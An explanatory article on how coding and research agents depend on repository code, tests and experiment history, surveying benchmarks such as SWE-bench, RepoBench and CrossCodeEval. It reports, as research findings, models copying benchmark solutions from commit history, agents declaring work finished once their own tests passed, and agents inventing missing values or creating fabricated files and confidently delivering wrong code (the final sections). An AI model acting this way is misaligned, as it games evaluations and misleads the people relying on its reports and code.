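# How much coding and research agents depend on repository code, logs and past experiment results

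## What a coding or research agent can see, and how dependence on it is measured

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. The model writes a command, a surrounding program called the harness runs it and appends the output to the text the model reads, and the model writes the next command. The harness also supplies the tools (usually a shell, a file editor and some way to search), the standing instructions, and any memory that lasts between sessions. A research agent works the same way, but its commands launch machine-learning experiments and its goal is a better result rather than a repaired program.

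Coding and research agents usually work inside a repository, the folder that holds a project's code, tests, settings, documents and a record of past changes. A model's context is everything it has in front of it when it produces its next output. The context window is the upper limit on that text, measured in tokens, which are pieces of text, often a word or part of one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two leading models of September 2026, have windows of about a million tokens, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. Many repositories are far larger. In SWE-bench, the benchmark behind much of the research on coding agents, the average task comes with 438,000 lines of code, as Jimenez, Yang and colleagues reported in *SWE-bench* (2023). At perhaps ten tokens a line, that is over four million tokens. So an agent works from only part of the repository. It has the files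 it has opened, the output of its commands, whatever the harness put in, and what the model retains from training.

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, so reading files that make no difference wastes money. Organizations that want to protect their code or research results also need to know what an agent loses when they limit its access.

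### One coding task and one research task

A coding task typically starts from an issue, a bug report or feature request posted to a project. One issue in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy's `kernS` function crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used a variable before giving it a value.

The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the repair. It might search for `kernS`, open the file that defines it, run the failing expression to reproduce the crash, edit a few lines, and then rerun the expression and the project's existing tests. It submits a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add. The graders apply the patch and run tests that the agent never saw. Some of these tests fail on the old code and must pass on the new code, while others already passed and must still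 pass, to catch repairs that break something else. The resolve rate is the share of issues whose patch passes every required test.

In the SymPy case, the hidden test checks the expression given in the report, which seems fair. Other hidden tests depend on details an agent cannot know. One issue in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asks for type hints in the diagrams that pylint draws. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, and many valid solutions fail for that reason alone, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Some of the failures that lower an agent's resolve rate are therefore due to missing information about the test rather than a lack of skill.

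For research, the usual example is computer scientist Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch loop. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts how he cut a language model's training script to about 630 lines and let agents improve it over hundreds of unattended experiments. In each round, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent changes the script, trains for a fixed time such as five minutes, and reads the score on validation data (text outside the training set). It keeps the change if the score improved and rolls it back otherwise. The individual changes tend to be small. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) documents one such loop, in which iteration 14 raised an optimizer setting from 0.95 to 0.97, iteration 27 swapped one normalization layer for another, and iteration 39 lengthened the training sequences.

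After a few dozen rounds, the agent also has earlier attempts to draw on, and harnesses differ a good deal in how much of that history they keep. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), the record is a spreadsheet file that lists each attempt's name, basic idea and metrics. In *TDAD* (2026), an agent improving a coding tool receives the full experiment history before every change. Only 4 of the 15 changes in that run were accepted, so the history was mostly a list of changes that had not helped. *Rehearse* (2026) adds a store of past outcomes, from which the loop retrieves similar attempts before it decides what to train next.

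A score alone can leave out the information an agent most needs. *Athanor* (2026) includes a turn from hour 12 of a run in which an agent was training another model. The agent compared the model's validation answers before training with its answers after 25 steps, and found that many still looped until they hit the length limit, which the final score would not have shown. It then read the trainer's code and rewrote part of it so that some training answers were generated word by word, using the same procedure as the validation answers.

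### The kinds of context

Five kinds of context recur in research on these agents:

- Cross-file code comes from files other than the one the agent is editing. A typical case is the definition of a function that the new lines have to call.
- Tests and their output include the project's own tests and the error messages that appear when the agent runs them. The hidden tests belong here only if an experimenter hands them over.
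- Project notes are documents such as README files, design notes, and instructions that developers write for agents. Records of earlier fixes do a similar job.
- The agent's own earlier steps are the commands it has run in the current task and what came back.
- Experiment history is the code, scores, logs and notes from earlier attempts at the same research problem.

A survey of 133 studies, *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found that current systems rely mainly on the repository's existing code and on knowledge of how to operate development tools. Use of repository history and experience from earlier repairs is growing, while knowledge of a project's architecture gets comparatively little attention.

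The amount of context an agent has is a poor guide to how well informed it is. In the runs that *StateTape* (2026) analyzed, the context grew from 5,900 tokens before the first edit to 28,600 after the thirtieth. By then, about 80% of it was irrelevant to the edit being made, while 58.5% of the tokens the edits needed were missing. The agent usually had the code it was about to change in its context, but lacked definitions and callers one step away in other files.

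### SWE-bench and its successors

Most experiments on coding agents draw their tasks from SWE-bench or one of its descendants. Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench by pairing real issues with the changes developers made to resolve them. The average issue is 195 words long, and the developers' fix edits about 33 lines in one or two of the repository's roughly 3,000 files. Finding those files and lines, which researchers call localization, is therefore a large part of the work.

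| Benchmark | First release | Tasks | Repositories | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2,294 | 12 | Real issues from popular Python projects |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 500 | 12 | Subset that developers checked by hand |
| SWE-bench-Live | May 2025 | 1,319 | 93 | Issues from 2024 onward, with automatic collection |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | 1,865 | 41 | Larger changes, some in private company code |

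OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. It had 93 developers screen 1,699 of them and discarded 68.3%, mostly because the issue was too vague or the tests could reject correct solutions. SWE-bench-Live addresses the risk that a model may have seen old public issues and their fixes in training. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) used only issues created since January 2024 and automated the collection so that new ones could be added. By June 2025, SWE-bench-Live had 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories.

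*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is designed to test harder work. Its reference solutions average 107 lines across 4.1 files, and 276 of its tasks come from the private code of startups. Each task includes a list of requirements and, where the tests rely on particular function names, a description of the interface.

OpenAI no longer recommends either Verified or Pro. In February 2026 it stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended Pro instead. It had audited 138 Verified tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and every frontier model it probed could reproduce parts of some tasks or fixes from memory. It withdrew its recommendation of Pro on July 8 (the date is from Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic*, 2026). By then the pass rate of frontier models on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to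 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An independent audit of 100 tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that the requirements often reveal details of the reference solution that the tests never check.

The damage to research on context depends on the flaw. An agent will normally fail a task that no correct patch can pass, with or without a given piece of information, so such a task only shrinks the measured difference. Vague descriptions are worse because they greatly inflate the measured value of letting an agent read the hidden tests. Leaks are probably worst of all. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models copied Pro solutions from the project's commit history, and hiding a source file will barely affect the performance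 of an agent that can do that.

### Taking information away and handing it over

There are two basic ways to measure how much an agent depends on a piece of information, c. S is the share of tasks the agent solves under given conditions.

Withholding effect of c = S(all) − S(all without c)

Supply effect of c = S(base + c) − S(base)

In a withholding experiment, the agent starts with access to everything, and the experimenter then makes c unavailable. In a supply experiment, the agent starts from some base condition, and the experimenter gives it c directly. The two would match if the base condition included everything except c and the agent had no way to obtain c. In practice, the agent in the base condition is often free to look for c itself.

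In a hypothetical example, an agent works through 100 issues in a company's billing software, and each repair has to call a function defined in another file. With access to the whole repository, the agent resolves 60 issues. When the experimenters block it from reading the files with those definitions, it resolves 45, so the withholding effect is 15 percentage points. When they restore access and paste the right definition into the prompt at the start of each task, it resolves 63, so the supply effect is 3 percentage points.

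Both numbers are correct. Supplying the definitions had a small effect because the agent was already finding most of them itself, so the experimenters mainly saved it from searching. The definitions matter more than the 3 points alone suggest.

The withholding effect can also miss dependence on information that the agent can get elsewhere. The agent still resolved 45 issues without reading the definitions. It may have guessed how to call a function from other places in the code that call it, or the function may have been in the model's parametric memory (what it retained from training), which is more likely for a famous public library than for private billing software. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) makes the general point that success depends on whether the necessary facts are present when the agent writes, whether they come from the context or from the model's prior knowledge.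 A small withholding effect therefore shows that the agent can do without access to c, but not that the information in c is unimportant. If a definition and a test both reveal the same argument names, removing either one may not reduce the agent's success rate, while removing both reduces it sharply.

The better design depends on the decision at hand: the withholding effect, measured with every other route to the contents closed, helps in deciding whether to lock a folder, and the supply effect helps in deciding whether to build a better search tool. *ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used the supply design with real issues. The researchers took information from the known correct solution, gave it to an agent one kind at a time, and left the agent to find everything else by exploring, with three runs per condition to reduce noise. The gains from different kinds of information did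 not simply add up, so both the supply and withholding effects of a piece of information depend on what else the agent has.

An agent's score also depends on the model and the harness (the software around the model), so a fair comparison keeps both the same. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on a smaller version of SWE-bench, depending on the harness. A gap between two products' scores can easily have nothing to do with what they could read.

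Any such change can be stated in percentage points or relative to the starting score. A fall from 60% to 45% is 15 points, or a relative fall of 25%. A fall from 20% to 5% is also 15 points, but a relative fall of 75%. Low starting scores therefore make relative changes look dramatic. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the files that the real fix had edited, instead of files from a keyword search, its resolve rate rose from 1.96% to 4.8%, which is a relative rise of about 145% but less than 3 points.

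The drop in an agent's score when information is withheld does not by itself show how much the agent depends on that information. When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and interface descriptions from SWE-Bench Pro's prompts, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, a drop of 17.5 percentage points, or about 68%. Part of that drop came from the grading, because without those descriptions the agents wrote more varied solutions, and the hidden tests could reject ones that worked.

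## Code completion with and without the repository's other files

The oldest experiments on cross-file context don't use agents. The experimenter takes a finished file, picks a line that uses something defined in another file, and cuts the file off just before that line. A language model then writes the missing line twice, once from the current file alone and once with code from other files pasted into the prompt. The difference in accuracy measures how much the extra code helps. Because the model has no tools for finding that code itself, the effect of supplying it and the effect of withholding it are the same number.

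*CROSSCODEEVAL* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a small banking program. The current file imports a module called `SQL_Control_Functions` under the short name `SCF`. It prints a menu, and if the user chooses to make a deposit, it asks for the amount. The next line has to record the deposit, and the correct version is `SCF.Transaction(mydb, acc_no, amount)`. The current file is enough to infer that the call probably starts with `SCF` and involves the account number and the amount. But it doesn't show that the function is called `Transaction` or that its first argument is `mydb`, presumably a database connection. `SCF.deposit(acc_no, amount)` would be a sensible but incorrect guess.

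Another file in the same repository, `Program.py`, has a similar menu that includes the missing call, and a simple search can find it. Ding and colleagues split the other files into ten-line chunks and compared each chunk with the last ten lines before the gap, using BM25, a standard formula that scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. They added the best matches, up to 512 tokens, to the prompt as comments. Researchers call this step retrieval.

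### RepoBench

*RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2023) is an early large benchmark for code completion that draws on a repository's other files. Its test set comes from 1,075 Python and 594 Java repositories created after February 9, 2023, so models of the time were unlikely to have seen them. The benchmark has three tasks. In the retrieval task, a system picks the most useful snippet from five or more candidates. In the completion task, the model receives snippets for everything the file imports and predicts the next line. The pipeline task combines the two steps, with far more candidate code than fits in the prompt.

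The hidden lines also come in three settings. A "cross-file-first" line is the file's first use of something from another file. A "cross-file-random" line is a later use, so earlier lines may reveal the answer. An "in-file" line uses nothing from other files, and is included to check that extra code doesn't make completion worse.

Liu and colleagues tested different prompts on Codex, the OpenAI model behind the early versions of GitHub Copilot. The table gives their Python results, with 5,000 lines per setting. Each score is the exact match rate, the percentage of lines that the model reproduced exactly.

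| What the prompt contained | Cross-file-first | Cross-file-random | In-file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 30 lines of the current file | 7.30 | 36.28 | 36.34 |
| Last 120 lines | 7.96 | 43.44 | 38.56 |
| Last 30 lines and import statements | 22.28 | 38.90 | 38.46 |
| Last 30 lines and cross-file snippets | 19.64 | 41.62 | 39.12 |
| Last 30 lines, imports and snippets | 28.38 | 43.30 | 41.24 |

Most of the rise from 7.30% to 28.38% in the first column comes from the current file's import statements, which were missing because the prompt kept only the last 30 lines. Restoring them raises the score to 22.28% without any code from other files, probably because the name of an imported module or class is often enough to guess the call. Adding snippets from other files then raises the score by about 6 points. Without the imports, the snippets add 12 points, since they contain some of the same names.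 Six points is the better estimate of what Codex lost without the other files, because no real editor would leave out the imports.

In the second column, 120 lines of the current file do as well as the snippets and imports together. If a file has already called a function, a model can use that call instead of the definition. The examples in this comparison come from RepoBench's training set, which contains older GitHub code that Codex may have seen. If so, Codex's scores without context are too high and the measured effect of the snippets is too small.

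The pipeline task used the newer repositories and gave Codex much more of the current file. On Python cross-file-first lines, Codex scored 26.75% with no cross-file code, 28.06% with random snippets from the repository, and 32.12% with the best retrieval method. It scored lower, at 30.59%, when the only cross-file code was the definition that RepoBench treats as the correct snippet, and reached at most 31.35% when random snippets filled the rest of the prompt. So similar code from the same project was useful in addition to the definition.

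### CrossCodeEval

Ding and colleagues used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to find lines that a model could not complete without other files. One test file in their collection imports a class called `CaseConverter` from elsewhere in the repository. They replaced the import with an empty class of the same name and ran Pylint, which reported that `CaseConverter` had no member called `camel_to_snake`. That name must therefore come from another file, so the line that uses it became a candidate for the benchmark. Given only the test file, the model CodeGen wrote `convert_camel_to_snake`, apparently taken from the name of the test. It wrote the correct name once the prompt included the class.

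The benchmark has 9,928 such lines in four programming languages. Ding and colleagues kept only the first use of each name in a file and dropped lines whose text appeared word for word in another file (a rule that would have excluded their own banking example). These are some of the exact-match scores:

| Model and language | Current file only | With retrieved code | With retrieval that sees the answer |
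|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 15.5B, Python | 8.82 | 15.72 | 21.01 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Python | 4.88 | 10.77 | 15.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Java | 12.30 | 19.12 | 22.72 |
| StarCoder 15.5B, C# | 4.47 | 13.57 | 20.08 |

For the last column, the experimenters added the correct line to the search query. The model still received only the search results, so the column gives an estimate of how much a better query could raise the score. For StarCoder in Python, the estimate was another 5 points.

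Retrieval roughly doubles some of these scores, but the benchmark contains only lines selected because they depend on other files. Ding and colleagues also removed every line that a small model, StarCoderBase-1B, could complete from the current file. That model's Python score without context is therefore 0.19%, which is not a measure of its ability. The filter removed fewer than 10% of the examples, so it probably distorted the larger models' scores much less. Still, the benchmark does not measure how often an ordinary line of code depends on another file, or how much a developer would lose over a day's work without the other files.

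Many completions also get worse with retrieved code, even when the total number correct rises. StarCoder completed 235 Python lines correctly from the current file alone. With retrieved code it completed 419 correctly, but it got 192 of the original 235 wrong. Irrelevant snippets may have caused some of these errors, and others may have been reasonable lines that did not match the repository's code.

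### Newer models on the same tasks

Researchers still use both RepoBench and CrossCodeEval. *Green AI* (2026), a study of the cost of code completion, drew 2,100 problems from RepoBench, with prompts of 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. In *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*, Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested several open models on 3,000 RepoBench lines per language, split evenly between the three settings. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B correctly completed 28.1% of the Java lines without cross-file code and 35.1% with it. In Python, its score rose from 25.7% to 29.4%. However, adding cross-file code broke 12% of the Java answers and 16% of the Python answers that it had gotten right without that code. On CrossCodeEval, the added code broke 82% of StarCoder's correct answers, but the two benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison.

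Dai and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, by reinforcement learning. The model wrote six candidate lines for each gap and earned a higher reward for candidates that were closer to the original text and had more correct names. With the same cross-file code in the prompt, its score rose from 19.97% to 35.93% in Python and from 26.80% to 42.47% in Java, well above the 32B model's scores. This was a far larger change than adding the cross-file code had made. Some of the improvement must come from practice at the format, because the training also rewarded the model for stopping after one line, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached 31.53% in Python. Even so, a model can fail to use the right code when it is in the prompt.

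A model can also fail when it has all the information it needs. *CARET* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on RepoEval-Line, a similar benchmark of 1,600 lines, giving it only the current file. The model's first-choice answer was right 27.62% of the time, but at least one of ten samples was right 40.31% of the time. Some of the additional correct answers are lucky guesses, but a wrong answer without context doesn't always show that the model needed another file.

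The kind of code supplied also matters. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) covers Pharo, a programming language with little public code. It found that showing models the most recently modified methods helped more than showing them the signatures (names and arguments) of other methods in the class or package. Adding the recent methods raised two measures of textual similarity by 14.5% and 20.2% over a prompt with no such context.

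All of these scores measure how closely a completion resembles the original code. Wang and colleagues defend exact match for single lines because a statement has far fewer equivalent forms than a whole function. But a line that names a temporary variable differently may work and still count as wrong. Exact match can also exaggerate the value of context, because a model can copy naming habits from other code in the same project, which raises its score even if the program works no better. Dai and colleagues did not run the completed code because setting up a working environment for so many repositories would have been impractical.

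### Code that gives the answer away

*SpecAgent* (Ma, Koul and colleagues, 2025) evaluated generated code by running it against unit tests. It used REPOCOD, a benchmark of 980 functions from 11 open-source projects, in which a model writes a function's body from its signature, its description and the surrounding file.

To test completion of whole functions, benchmark builders usually delete a function's body but leave the rest of the repository unchanged, including code that calls the function and tests that check it. A developer writing the function for the first time would normally have no such callers. The callers show what arguments the function takes and what it should return, and a search for related code can even retrieve the tests that will grade the answer. Part of any improvement that seems to come from cross-file context is therefore due to leaked information about the solution.

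Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HumanEvo*, had already named this problem future context leakage. In one of their examples, a search for code to help with a function from January 2019 returned a function from September 2022. They collected 400 functions and rolled each repository back to just before the function existed. Evaluations on the latest version of the repository had overstated performance by 10.0% to 61.1%. Rolling back lowered success by an average of 14.0% for functions that depend on their own class, and by 30.9% for functions that depend on code outside it, which are the functions cross-file context is supposed to help most.

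Ma and colleagues could not get HumanEvo's software environment to work, so they made a cleaned version of REPOCOD. One agent deleted each target function along with its callers and other traces, and a second agent scored the result from 0 to 5 and sent back anything below 4. Their own system, SpecAgent, explores a repository in the background before the developer starts typing. It prepares 12 blocks of context for each file, nine with existing code and patterns and three with guesses at functions the developer might add next. The table shows how often the completed function passed its tests, in percent:

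| Model writing the function | Agent preparing the context | No cross-file context | Cleaned repository | Repository with leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.22 | 27.86 | 30.92 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.37 | 27.96 | 34.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-Coder | 16.22 | 20.20 | 24.08 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-Coder | 18.37 | 24.69 | 27.14 |

With Claude's context, the larger model appears to gain 15.9 points with leaks and 9.6 without. Across the four rows, leaks inflate the gain by 26% to 97%. The gains without leaks still come partly from the agent's guesses. When Claude supplied only material retrieved from the cleaned repository, each model gained a little under 5 points.

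The cleaning also left some of the deleted logic in place. In seaborn, a Python library for charts, the first agent deleted a function called `color_palette` and removed the calls to it from another file. To keep that file working, the agent added a helper called `_process_palette`, which repeats much of the deleted function's logic. Leftovers like this would make the "clean" scores too high, so the real inflation may be larger than the table shows.

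Ma and colleagues list RepoBench and CrossCodeEval among the affected benchmarks. The problem is probably milder in these two, because a function normally exists before another file calls it, so showing the model its definition is fair. But retrieval can also return other calls to the same function, and a single snapshot of a repository does not show whether those were written before or after the call being completed.

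None of these experiments lets the model that writes the code look anything up. This is realistic for suggestions that must appear quickly as a developer types. Coding agents can search for definitions and revise their work, as Wang and colleagues point out, but they are much slower. A completion benchmark would mark `SCF.deposit(acc_no, amount)` wrong in the banking program, but an agent that wrote it could run the program, get an error because the module has no such function, and open `SQL_Control_Functions` to find the right one.

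## Removing required facts from repositories built for the test

To measure how much an agent depends on a piece of information, experimenters have to make sure the agent can't get it anywhere else, which is very hard in a popular open-source project. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues therefore invented libraries and built small repositories for *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, so that they knew which facts each edit needed and where each fact was.

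### Counting the facts an edit lacks

Mohammadi and colleagues treat a coding task as a graph whose nodes are facts that matter to the patch, such as a function's name, a configuration value, or a rule for upgrading a library. A line joins two facts if changing one requires changing the other. Import statements reveal some of these lines, but a test can depend on a sentence in the documentation without any visible link in the code.

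For an edit e, the number of facts that the agent needs but does not have is

D(e) = |C \ (R ∪ K)|

Mohammadi and colleagues define coherence debt as the number of facts in C that are in neither R nor K. C is the set of facts the edit needs, R is the set in the agent's context when it writes the edit, and K is the set in the model's parametric memory.

Suppose an edit to a payment function needs five facts. The agent has read two of them, and the model can recall two from training, including one that the agent has read. Together these cover three facts, so D(e) is 2. The formula counts a recalled fact the same as a fact in the prompt, which is the main prediction the experiments test.

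A debt of zero does not guarantee a correct edit. The agent may still reason badly, or two of its facts may conflict, as when agents in the same study followed an outdated coding standard instead of the working code. C also depends on the solution, because two correct patches may need different facts. Nobody can observe C or K directly in an ordinary repository, and an estimate of the debt on SWE-bench, based on the files that agents had read, predicted success no better than chance.

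### Invented and renamed libraries

Four of the tasks are migrations, which involve updating code to work with a new version of a library. The libraries are fictional: Sprocket in Rust, Grimwire in Go, Kestrix in Python and Zynet in JavaScript. Each task has three files to edit and 12 requirements that a script can check. In Kestrix, for example, the new code has to replace `Schema` with `kestrix.Model`, change `strict = True` to `mode = 'strict'`, and create objects with `Foo.spawn()`.

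In the closed-book version, the model received a task description but no files or tools, and none of the 154 trials met any requirement. When the prompt included the change log and the old source files, 299 of 300 trials met at least 9 of the 12 requirements, and 213 met all 12. The one trial that met fewer than 9 described the changes instead of writing the files.

Nobody could guess `Foo.spawn()`, so the zero is unsurprising. Mohammadi and colleagues present this comparison as a calibration of the two extremes. The checks also look for particular pieces of text, which rewards a model for copying the change log. As a safeguard, the researchers required the code to parse or pass a type check, and they compared it with migrations they had written themselves. A fifth invented library, Flareforge, was easier to guess because it handles errors in a way common in Rust and Elm. Without documentation,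 five model families most often met 3 of its 12 requirements. The harm from missing documentation therefore depends partly on how conventional the library is.

*SE-Bench* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast with a version of NumPy, the main Python library for numerical work, in which 268 functions had been given nonsense names. For example, `numpy.mean` became `zwc.kocito`. Without documentation, the small model Qwen3-8B solved no task in 64 attempts. With the relevant documentation, it solved 85.3% of the tasks that needed one function and 70.5% of those that needed several, counting a task as solved if any of the 64 attempts worked. With ordinary NumPy, it solved over 90% of both. Most of the remaining gap came from the model writing names like `zwc.mean`, which combine the new library name with the old function name, even though the right name was in the prompt.

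Mohammadi and colleagues also used a real library, Pydantic, which Python programs use to check data. The task was to move two small web applications from version 1 to version 2, checked by 79 tests. When models worked from memory alone, 32 of 36 trials passed the same 53 tests. The researchers then kept Pydantic's behavior but changed its names, so that `pydantic` became `valirex` and `BaseModel` became `RexBase`. After this change, 66 of 70 trials, across seven model families, passed the same 24 tests. Those 24 mostly cover ordinary application code, while the failures involve the renamed rules for validation and settings. The fall from 53 to 24 tests, or from 67% to 30%, is the effect of withholding what the models remembered about Pydantic.

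The seven families' identical results on Pydantic may come from failed imports rather than from remembering exactly the same parts of the library. In a related experiment, the researchers noted that code for a heavily renamed library often failed to import, and that every such trial got the same score. A single bad import can therefore produce identical results from models that know quite different things.

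That related experiment also checked which names the models wrote. In 52 trials, the researchers supplied new names for 5, 10 or 19 of Pydantic's symbols. Models used the new name correctly for only 30% of the symbols when 5 were renamed, and for 18% when 10 or 19 were. They used both the old and the new name for 8% of the symbols when 5 were renamed, 35% when 10 were and 39% when 19 were. In the formula, memory can only help, but a model that remembers an outdated name may write it even when the correct one is in its context.

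### Withholding one number at a time

The most exact experiment uses tasks made of eight separate units. Each unit consists of three Python files that depend on one randomly chosen whole number. The number appears in only one place, and the agent has to write it, or a value calculated from it, directly into the files instead of importing it. If the number were 417, the first file might need 417, the second 420, and the third a value calculated from 420. Four tests check each unit, so each task has 32 tests.

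If the agent can read all eight numbers, it should pass all 32 tests. If the researchers remove the number from one unit, the agent cannot write the first value, and so cannot calculate the others, and all four tests fail. With k numbers missing, the expected score is therefore

tests passed = 4 × (8 − k)

The researchers ran the experiment in two ways. In one, they withheld the numbers from the information passed to a worker agent. In the other, they removed the numbers from the repository, either by deleting the file that held each number or by replacing its contents with a meaningless stub of the same length. Each result in the table comes from six trials.

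| Numbers withheld | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected tests passed | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Withheld from the worker (mean) | 32.0 | 24.0 | 16.7 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Replaced with a stub (median) | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| File deleted (median) | – | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

The tests contain the expected values, so the researchers hid the tests from the agents to make the numbers unobtainable. They also rejected any set of random numbers in which two were equal or one could be mistaken for a unit's number, which ruled out two of the first eight sets. They chose at random which units to damage because, if the damaged units came first, an agent working in order would find two broken units, assume the rest were broken too, and stop.

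The straight line in the table is unsurprising because the design almost guarantees it. An agent can't guess a random number, and the units share nothing, so each missing number makes the agent fail that unit's four tests. The only open question was whether agents would fail more tests than that, by abandoning the whole task or damaging the intact units while trying to repair the others. Neither happened much. With six numbers missing, the typical agent still finished the other two units correctly.

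Within a unit, though, one missing number ruins all three files. The claim that "nothing cascades" holds in this experiment only because the researchers divided the repository into isolated units. Real programs aren't divided this way, and a wrong value in a shared settings file can affect code throughout a project.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) assembled 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from 140 open-source projects to test how agents handle work that builds on earlier work. Ten coding agents completed 95% of the requests on average when they received them one at a time, but only 51% when each request built on the agent's own earlier code. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the difference to mistakes the agents missed. The agents declared a request finished once their own tests passed, and when asked whether a piece of code was correct, they were right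 53% of the time. Code that had passed a check was nearly as good a base for later requests as human-written code.

BOBA did not withhold any facts, but a wrong guess at a missing value is the kind of mistake that would carry over into later requests. Losing exactly four tests per fact is therefore probably close to the minimum for connected code.

A much smaller comparison in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* also suggests that connections matter. OpenAI's agent Codex CLI (not the older Codex model) succeeded in 2 of 6 runs when it divided the Pydantic migration among several subagents, compared with 3 of 3 when it worked alone. On 12 independent fixes, it succeeded in all three runs either way. With so few runs, the difference on the migration could easily be due to chance.

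### Distance and effort

Mohammadi and colleagues also tested whether a fact becomes less useful when it appears far from where the model needs it. They put a unit's number in the prompt, added up to 128,000 characters of irrelevant text, and then gave an instruction that required the number. Anthropic's Sonnet, working with tools, succeeded in all 24 trials at every distance and in none of 24 when the number was missing. DeepSeek and Qwen models without tools were equally reliable at up to 200,000 characters.

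These results rule out a large effect of distance for this task, but perfect scores could hide a small one. At about four characters a token, 128,000 characters is only about 32,000 tokens, a small part of a modern context window. The task was also very easy. When Qwen had to do some arithmetic on the number, its success rate fell to between 8% and 19%, although it still didn't decline steadily with distance.

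Longer inputs did hurt performance in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), which tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. A similar drop appeared when that information came immediately before the question, so input length may matter even where a fact's position does not. Copying a number probably requires too little reasoning to reveal the problem. Having the model repeat the relevant evidence before solving the task helped.

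Another test measured whether agents forget rules during a long session. The repository stated 16 coding rules once, and the agent then worked through up to 96 unrelated tasks, seeing each one only after finishing the last. In all seven trials, the agent followed every rule throughout without rereading them, as its context grew to about 140,000 tokens. But the rules stayed in the context window the whole time. In longer sessions, harnesses often replace older text with a summary, a step called compaction. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that compaction can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. The experiments on distance and forgetting don't cover that kind of loss.

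Using more tokens made little difference to scores either. Five combinations of model and harness attempted the tasks with zero, four and eight numbers withheld. Four of them scored exactly 100%, 50% and 0%. The fifth, which used Anthropic's small model Haiku, got the same scores except for 53% with four numbers withheld. With nothing withheld, Haiku used 5.7 million input tokens and Anthropic's Opus used 459,000, a 12.5-fold difference, but both scored 100%. The harness resends the conversation at every turn, so input tokens add up quickly when an agent takes many small steps. The difference in cost is probably much smaller, because providers charge far less for text they have already processed.

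The agents could not have recovered the removed numbers, which were random and no longer existed. The more useful finding is that an agent may be active without learning anything. As the researchers removed more numbers, the agents' attempts to read the missing files rose from 5.5 to 10 and then 13. The researchers also used the log to estimate how much of the required information an agent had read. This measure gave a perfect score when every number was missing, because agents had created the missing files themselves and the measure counted those files as information.

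### Guessing or reporting the gap

A test suite gives the same score to an agent that stops and asks for a missing value as to one that invents it, though the invented value is far worse for whoever uses the code. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore deleted all eight numbers and recorded what each agent did. They counted a trial as "blocked" if the agent said in its closing message that it couldn't proceed or asked for the missing value.

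| Harness | Model | Reported being blocked | Carried on without the file | Created the missing file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus | 8 of 8 | none | none |
| Claude Code | Fable | 6 of 8 | 2 | none |
| Claude Code | Sonnet | 2 of 8 | 6 | none |
| Claude Code | Haiku | 1 of 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5 | 0 of 8 | 8 | none |
| opencode | GLM-5.2 | 0 of 6 | 6 | none |

GPT-5 and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, confidently delivered a wrong migration every time. Other agents left placeholders or wrote numbers with no basis. In one trial, the agent created all eight missing files, filled them with invented values and continued the task.

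The researchers conclude that reporting a gap is a property of the model. The four Anthropic models support this, since they ran in the same harness and ranged from one report in eight trials to eight in eight. The comparison between companies is weaker because GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 each ran in a different harness. The GLM-5.2 result calls for particular caution because the researchers found that opencode searched the wrong folder and dropped that combination from the test of effort. The samples are also tiny, and even eight reports in eight trials are compatible with a true rate as low as about 63%. Haiku's rate is more certain because it was also measured in a separate set of 96 trials, where Haiku reported being blocked 13.5% of the time. In half of those trials, the number was replaced with a note that it had been withheld for a trial, which made no detectable difference.

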